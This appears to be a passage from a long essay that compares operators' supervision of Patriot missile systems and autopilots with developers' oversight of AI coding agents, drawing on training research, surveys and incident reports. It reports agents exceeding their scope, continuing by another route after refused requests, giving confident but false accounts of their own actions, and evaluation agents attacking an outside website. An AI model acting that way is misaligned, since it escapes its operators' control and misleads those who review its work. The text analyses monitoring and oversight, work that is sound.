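If a display cannot cover an unforeseen situation, the operator has to handle it. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) distinguishes two skills that a Patriot crew needs. Routine expertise means performing reliably when a situation is what it appears to be, while adaptive expertise means recognising that a situation doesn't fit the known procedures and working out what to do instead.

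The distinction depends on how experienced people decide under pressure. In the psychologist Gary Klein's account, which Hawley and Mares adopt, they recognise a pattern, recall what worked last time and imagine carrying out that action before taking it. They seldom compare options. This makes them fast, but it also means practice can mislead them. A friendly jet displayed with a missile symbol fits the pattern of a missile, and a crew that has repeatedly drilled the response to missiles will reach the wrong answer sooner.

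Hawley and Mares propose building adaptive expertise on routine expertise. Crews first master ordinary scenarios with no tricks, then face increasingly unfamiliar ones. After each unfamiliar scenario, an instructor explains why their decisions were right or wrong. The same people train together and learn to share work and back each other up, as airline crews do. Trainers have to keep writing new scenarios, because after about three uses with the same group, a scenario loses its value as the crew begins to recognise it and tailor its actions to it.

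In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) think the Defense Science Board's unannounced surprises are necessary but not enough. They warn that an abnormal event becomes routine once it is part of the training programme. If trainers just add a false missile track and a broken IFF set to the exercises, crews will learn to handle only those two faults. Trainers should present each event as an example of a class of failures, most of which nobody has seen yet.

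Hawley and colleagues also want crews to know where the automation is weak. They cite experiments suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if they have been told what goes wrong and why, although a machine that is right less than 75% of the time may be worse than none. Developers would have to test the system until it fails and tell crews honestly what they found. An operator could then trust it against ballistic missiles but doubt it when friendly aircraft are nearby. Hawley and colleagues admit that even well-prepared operators may not be able to make such distinctions in the time they have, and they call for research on this.

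Learning to operate a Patriot battery well takes far longer than the Army allowed. An American officer could qualify to control a battery's fire after about eight months of training. The same job took at least 31 months in Israel, including time spent with a unit, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. Hawley and Mares cite a rule of thumb that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. One battalion expected its crews to reach the highest level of certification within 270 days of arrival. At the same pace, 270 days is about 1,850 hours, or 37% of the 5,000.

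The comparison shows that other organisations considered eight months too short, but it doesn't show that longer training prevents mistakes. Hawley and colleagues don't claim that either benchmark is right, and they give no error rates for Israeli and American crews. The 5,000-hour figure is a general estimate for complex activities, and hours spent on familiar drills would presumably do little to improve a crew's ability to adapt. Extra training time may also be hard to use well. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and colleagues watched a unit prepare for a test of new Patriot software, and the soldiers completed the training events without reaching the required performance.

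In the Army study *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked each to rank eight problems by how badly they could damage a mission, with eight as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average rank, at 6.9. Poor awareness of the active mode averaged 4.3, and automation bias, which had worried the 2003 investigators most, averaged 3.0.

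Most soldiers said that their training had stressed the danger of accepting the system's recommendation to fire without question, so this may be a success for the reforms, but it may also mean that soldiers are overlooking a risk. The specialists who knew the system best seemed more worried about automation bias than the others, though the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. Even a crew member who is determined to question the system may not know what to ask. Drzymala and colleagues found that soldiers who understood the system poorly could fail to recognise a fault and so assume that the system was right.

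Their seven proposals include teaching operators why the system does something as well as which setting to change, having them trace the consequences of an action through several steps, and grading supervision skills separately from the result of the exercise. Separate grading is particularly sensible because a crew can shoot down the right target by following a recommendation it never checked. The proposals come from interviews and observation, so they reflect what experienced people think is missing and don't show what would reduce errors. Long watches are also hard to reproduce in training, because crews abroad work for 12 to 24 hours at a time and exercises at home seldom last long enough to train people to stay alert.

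### Surprising pilots on purpose

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that their regular checks already included. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. The pilots knew the correct responses, but their training had given them little practice in recognising when to use them.

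This supports Hawley's complaint about rote drills and suggests that part of the failure lies in preparation. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulated aircraft largely unfamiliar to them, ten in a predictable order and ten in a varied, unpredictable one. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but in a surprise test afterwards they understood the problem better and flew better than the first group. The two groups performed about equally in control tests that did not depend on the practised knowledge.

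This remedy changes the order and circumstances of practice without adding hours. But with ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and a test on the same day cannot show whether it lasts until an emergency several years later. The experimenters also designed the surprise scenario so that the practised knowledge would apply. The study is therefore good evidence that varied practice helps people use what they know in new circumstances, but weaker evidence about events like those on the Lion Air flight, where what the crew knew about the controls was misleading.

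### Freezing the remedy before choosing the fault

A fairer test would have separate teams design the remedy and choose the faults, working independently. The first team would develop the best display and training it could for an airliner, then hand over the finished version with a list of every fault it had considered. The second team, which had not seen the display, would collect faults from recent incidents and invent others. A referee would sort these into faults on the first team's list and unlisted ones.

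Three groups of equally experienced pilots would then each fly a long, uneventful simulator session that ended in a single fault. The first group would monitor the automation with today's display and training, the second would monitor it with the improved versions, and the third would fly by hand with the same improvements. The faults would have to be in the aircraft or its surroundings, such as a blocked sensor or ice, so that all three groups faced the same problem.

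If the improvements work at all, the second group should do better than the first on listed faults. Results on the unlisted faults would distinguish between the explanations. The table shows the percentage of pilots who recover in time, using invented figures for illustration.

| Monitoring, today's versions | Monitoring, improved | By hand, improved | What the pattern would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
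| 40% | 75% | 75% | Poor design and preparation caused most of the failures |
| 40% | 50% | 75% | Monitoring weakens people even with good displays and training |
| 40% | 45% | 45% | The remedies work mainly for what their designers foresaw |

Distinguishing 50% from 75% would take about 55 pilots in each group for each kind of fault, or 330 in all, by the same calculation as for the takeover test. The second group should also fly normally with the new display for a year and then face another unlisted fault, because pilots fresh from a course have not spent long watching a reliable machine.

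## Whether AI agents are harder to anticipate and control

An autopilot's manufacturer documents its modes, so an engineer designing a display for it can look them up. An AI agent has no such list. Its behaviour comes from training, and it chooses its own steps. For example, a coding agent fixing a bug may search the project's files, edit several of them, run commands and tests, and try another approach if the tests fail. Its operator, usually a software developer, is still responsible for the result.

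Researchers disagree about whether AI agents pose the same problem as earlier automation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) interpret developers' difficulties with coding agents using Bainbridge's ironies and Klein's work on common ground, both of which are far older than those agents. If they are right, much of what researchers learned in cockpits should apply to AI agents too. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in power grids and other infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that learned systems can handle the kinds of variation found in their training data but may behave unpredictably in truly new conditions. If so, knowing the system better would help least in those conditions, where operators most need to anticipate it, and people would have to limit what it may do. Sharma and Pursiainen present no measurements, so their argument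 has to be tested against studies of people who supervise agents.

### How an agent differs from an autopilot

A pilot could look up what "33" means in each of the A320's descent modes, and Degani's method of comparing state diagrams needs written rules of that kind. A coding agent also has a few modes, such as one for drafting a plan without editing anything. These limit what it may do but don't determine what it will write.

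The same request can also lead to different actions on different runs. A language model gives each possible next fragment of text a score, and the program that runs the model usually picks one at random, with probability:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / θ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / θ)

Here zᵢ is the score of fragment i, and θ is a setting called the temperature. If only two fragments are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at 0.2. Lowering the temperature makes runs easier to repeat but not necessarily easier to predict, because a slightly different request or file can still lead the agent to act differently.

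Agents are harder to anticipate over long chains of actions. An operator who predicts each step correctly 99% of the time would predict ten steps in a row correctly 90% of the time, but 100 in a row only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they aren't, and many unforeseen steps are harmless or correct an earlier mistake. Still, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who reported that after half an hour or an hour an agent "starts doing random things" that nobody had asked for.

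Agents also change more often than aircraft do. Pilots had trouble with three slightly different versions of the Boeing 737-300's software, while a developer may get a new model several times a year. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed didn't know which model the agent used and thought another team had set it up. An operator who doesn't know that a model has been replaced may wrongly rely on experience with the old one.

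| What the operator has to foresee | Autopilot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The next act | Follows written rules, though the pilot may not know them | Can differ between runs of the same task |
| The course of the whole task | Depends on weather, traffic and controllers | Depends on what the agent finds and on its own earlier choices |
| The outer limits | Built in by the manufacturer | Set by the permissions and the isolated workspace, or "sandbox", that the operator provides |

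AI agents and autopilots differ most in the first row. In the last row, an agent can be as predictable as an autopilot if someone has set the limits and they work.

### What an agent offers in return

An agent can set out its plan in ordinary language before it acts, and the operator can question it. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study put a good deal of work into this, drafting plans with the agent, asking why it proposed two components when one might do, and breaking large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the central lines of code by hand when the plan kept missing the point. Suchman's copier users could not have done any of this with the help program.

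An operator can also stop a coding agent between steps, and usually nothing gets worse while the operator decides what to do. This is a large advantage over flying an aircraft in descent, but it disappears when the agent acts on something outside its workspace, such as a company's live database. Developers can normally restore an edited file from an earlier version, but they can't recall a password the agent has sent to someone else.

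An agent's plan helps operators anticipate its actions only if the agent follows it. Its explanation of an action is also generated text, and may not describe what caused the action. One developer estimated that an agent was wrong about why it had done something about 10% of the time, but still sounded confident. Steering an agent mid-task also works less well than stopping it. Another developer found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

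### What developers watch and what they skip

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and 12 used agents daily. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched agents work, and the researchers suspect that this was because the tasks were small and quick. The finding may therefore not apply to an agent that works for hours.

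The developers talked most about reviewing the result, which was hard because they had not written the code. They relied on rules of thumb, such as assuming that the agent had done what its plan described, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew least about the subject. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Such agreement may be weak evidence if the agents learned from similar data, because both could make the same error, as the two Patriot batteries did when they mistook a jet for a missile.

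Two surveys from 2026 suggest that more people now watch AI agents as they work, or at least say they do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September.

| What respondents said they do | Wu and colleagues | Salerno and colleagues |
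|---|---|---|
| Watch and intervene, or interrupt and redirect | 57% | 69.2% |
| Limit the agent beforehand | 53% | 50.5% |
| Check the result at the end | Not asked in this form | 52.3% |
| Let it run with little monitoring | Not asked in this form | 40.2% |
| Log or audit its actions | 20% | Not asked, but 57.9% want lasting records |

Neither survey used a random sample, and both relied on self-reports. Wu and colleagues also had to discard almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions, many because people had finished too quickly to have read the questions. The figures show that practice varies widely, but they can't establish how common each habit is.

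In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 of the 115 respondents must have given both answers. Both can be true, because a person can understand how an agent works in general and still doubt a particular report. One interviewee said that trusting the tool "doesn't mean it does what it claims to". But almost half the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent, so the survey probably overstates how many people fully understand their agents.

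### Why they step in

Developers mostly intervene because the agent has misunderstood them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent misread the task or went in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

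This looks much like the breakdown in coordination that Woods and Sarter described, and is the best evidence in these studies that the problem is an old one. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) suggests why it may be harder to repair. In this experiment, 142 people played a communication game with either another person or a language model. Pairs of people understood each other much more accurately than mixed pairs. Instructing the model to communicate more like a person shortened its messages and made mixed pairs slightly more accurate, but they still did clearly worse than two people. Yet 59% of the people with this more humanlike partner took it for a human. A machine can therefore sound like a person while being much worse than one at establishing a shared meaning.

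An agent can also surprise its operator while staying within its permissions. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking and continued with a new approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that current permission systems don't distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

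### Approving without looking

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or open certain files. The developer has to judge the action before it happens, often while busy with other work, and its effects may never appear in the finished code. Wu and colleagues asked people about seven types of action and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or other connected services.

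Developers who reviewed the agent's code closely were hardly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who read the list of changed lines were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files.

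Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long each person had used agents. The result suggests that telling developers about such problems does little to make them review actions more closely, though it doesn't show that warnings make people careless.

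Repetition is a more likely cause. Anthropic's engineering post about its Claude Code agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Salerno and colleagues cite its figure that users approve 93% of requests, and a third of their own respondents said they had become less careful over time. The 93% figure alone doesn't show whether users are careful. If 93 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93%, but so could a careless user who rejected seven at random.

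An experiment by a researcher named Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, comes closer to measuring what approval achieves. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work in one of three ways: approving each action, leaving the decision to an automated reviewer, or writing their own rules beforehand. The rules that people wrote stopped less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask me", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. This casts doubt on securing control in advance by letting users set the limits, though a security team that writes limits professionally might do better.

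### What the session records add

Because surveys can't show what people actually do, Wu and colleagues cite a study of usage records, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's models. New users let the agent run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two consecutive user messages.

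Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that developers may be shifting their attention from approving to watching. A press report by The Decoder said of the same increase that users were not intervening much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did not intervene in about 91% of turns.

Part of the increase in interruptions may also come from people switching off approval requests. People who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but once they switch the requests off, they can only interrupt it. Anthropic notes that the agent asks for approval by default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may come from users eventually changing a setting they never liked. The users who reach 750 sessions also exclude anyone who gave up on the tool earlier. The records measure how often people interrupt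 much better than surveys do, but they don't show how many unwanted actions went unnoticed, which is needed to judge whether human monitoring works.

### Can people predict what a model will do?

No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately operators of a coding agent can predict its next action. The closest work is on single questions and answers.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how seeing a model answer one question, correctly or wrongly, changes people's expectations of how it will do on another. The researchers collected about 19,000 such judgements and found them fairly regular. When mistakes had serious consequences, however, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to use it for. A person who solves a difficult physics problem can nearly always count the letters in a word, so people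 who see a model solve the problem will trust it to count, and it may fail. They wouldn't have the same reason to trust a weaker model that got the physics wrong.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), about 300 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be right. They overestimated its accuracy after reading its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no better. Their judgements improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence scores.

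Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and they tested answers to questions rather than actions in the middle of a long task. They support the limited conclusion that people judge models by rules that work for other people and by how the text sounds. The second result is encouraging because wording is easy to change.

### Finding out afterwards

Two cases at OpenAI show how late an operator can learn what its agents have done. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents running in one of the company's evaluations probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the company found out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI also learned only in August that its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June.

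In July, the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it, so the skill of the people who might have intervened made no difference. These cases are poor evidence about a developer watching one agent work, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from two incidents that came to light. But OpenAI was unusually well placed to notice the attack, because it had built the agents and was running them on its own systems.

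### The case that better monitoring will close the gap

Most of what a coding agent does leaves a written record, and a second program can check each action before it takes effect. But only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey keep logs or audit them. Late discovery of problems may therefore reflect developers' neglect more than anything inherent in agents.

Software can also choose better moments to interrupt. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, built a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to learn when to check in, and that enforces fixed limits outside the language model. They compared it with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 file changes. For a cautious developer, four of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig checked in six times and caught all four. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, checked in twice and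 missed two changes that the instructions had told it to raise. This result favours a check that doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. But the test was very small, the developers were invented, and the judge was another language model. Hedwig also interrupted an easy-going developer four times unnecessarily.

For now, agents go wrong often enough that their operators also get plenty of practice at stepping in. Bainbridge worried about people who hardly ever see a failure, and the Dutch airline pilots had about three surprises a year. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. A developer who has 20 turns a day and interrupts 9% of them would step in nearly twice a day.

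### The case that it will not

More records help only if someone reads them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Although 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

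A clearer display has not yet shown much benefit. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared eight developers who had a live diagram of the project, highlighting what the agent was changing, with eight who had only the usual chat. The two groups understood the project about equally well afterwards. Those with the diagram reported more mental demand and less trust in the agent, which could be good if they had been too trusting. With groups this small, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one and a half standard deviations, so it can't rule out a useful effect.

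Using another language model to do the reading solves the problem of volume but adds a second learned system, which may have the same blind spots as the first. A monitor that learns from past approvals has a further weakness. Salerno and colleagues found that people often approve out of habit or haste, so the monitor could mistake their fatigue for a preference. And if agents improve until a developer steps in twice a year instead of twice a day, Bainbridge's argument implies that developers will lose the practice that now protects them.

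The two cases partly involve different errors. A monitor can recognise a deleted database or a connection to a forbidden address because people can define those errors in advance, and it will probably shorten the delay in such cases a great deal. Misreading the task is the more common reason for stepping in. To catch that, the monitor would have to identify what the developer wanted, which Suchman would say the request never fully specified. The agent can at least ask. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, but that helps only when the agent detects the ambiguity.

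### Scoring predictions against the best possible

Researchers could test whether agents are a new problem by measuring how predictable they are to anyone at all. They would save an agent's state in the middle of a task, restart it from there many times and sort its next actions into types, such as editing a certain file, running the tests or asking a question. Nobody can be right more often than someone who always names the commonest action:

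best possible accuracy = average over situations of maxₐ P(a | situation)

Here P(a | situation) is the share of restarts in which the agent takes action a. If it edits the same file in 70 restarts out of 100, the best possible score in that situation is 70%. The researchers need many restarts, because a few would make the agent look more regular than it is.

Developers who use the agent every day would then predict its next five actions and say how sure they were. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used a similar procedure, showing people three complete runs by a simple computer-controlled character and the beginning of a fourth, then asking for the next five steps. Some of the characters followed a fixed script, so the same design would allow a comparison between the agent and a machine that has written rules. The figures in the table are invented.

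| Best possible | Developers | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | The agent is regular, but its operators don't know its habits. This is the old problem, and displays and training could help |
| 60% | 57% | Operators already predict about as well as anyone could. Limits and ways of undoing mistakes matter more |
| 95%, falling to 60% for developers after an unannounced update | 90% before the update | Operators can learn an agent, but not as fast as it changes |

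A second experiment would test monitoring. Researchers would plant harmless but unwanted actions in long tasks, some of them forbidden commands and others plausible misreadings of the request, and record how long developers took to notice each one with and without the monitor. About 80 developers in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of actions caught in time. Developers in the monitor group should first use it for several months with few real failures, because they may stop reading its alerts over time.
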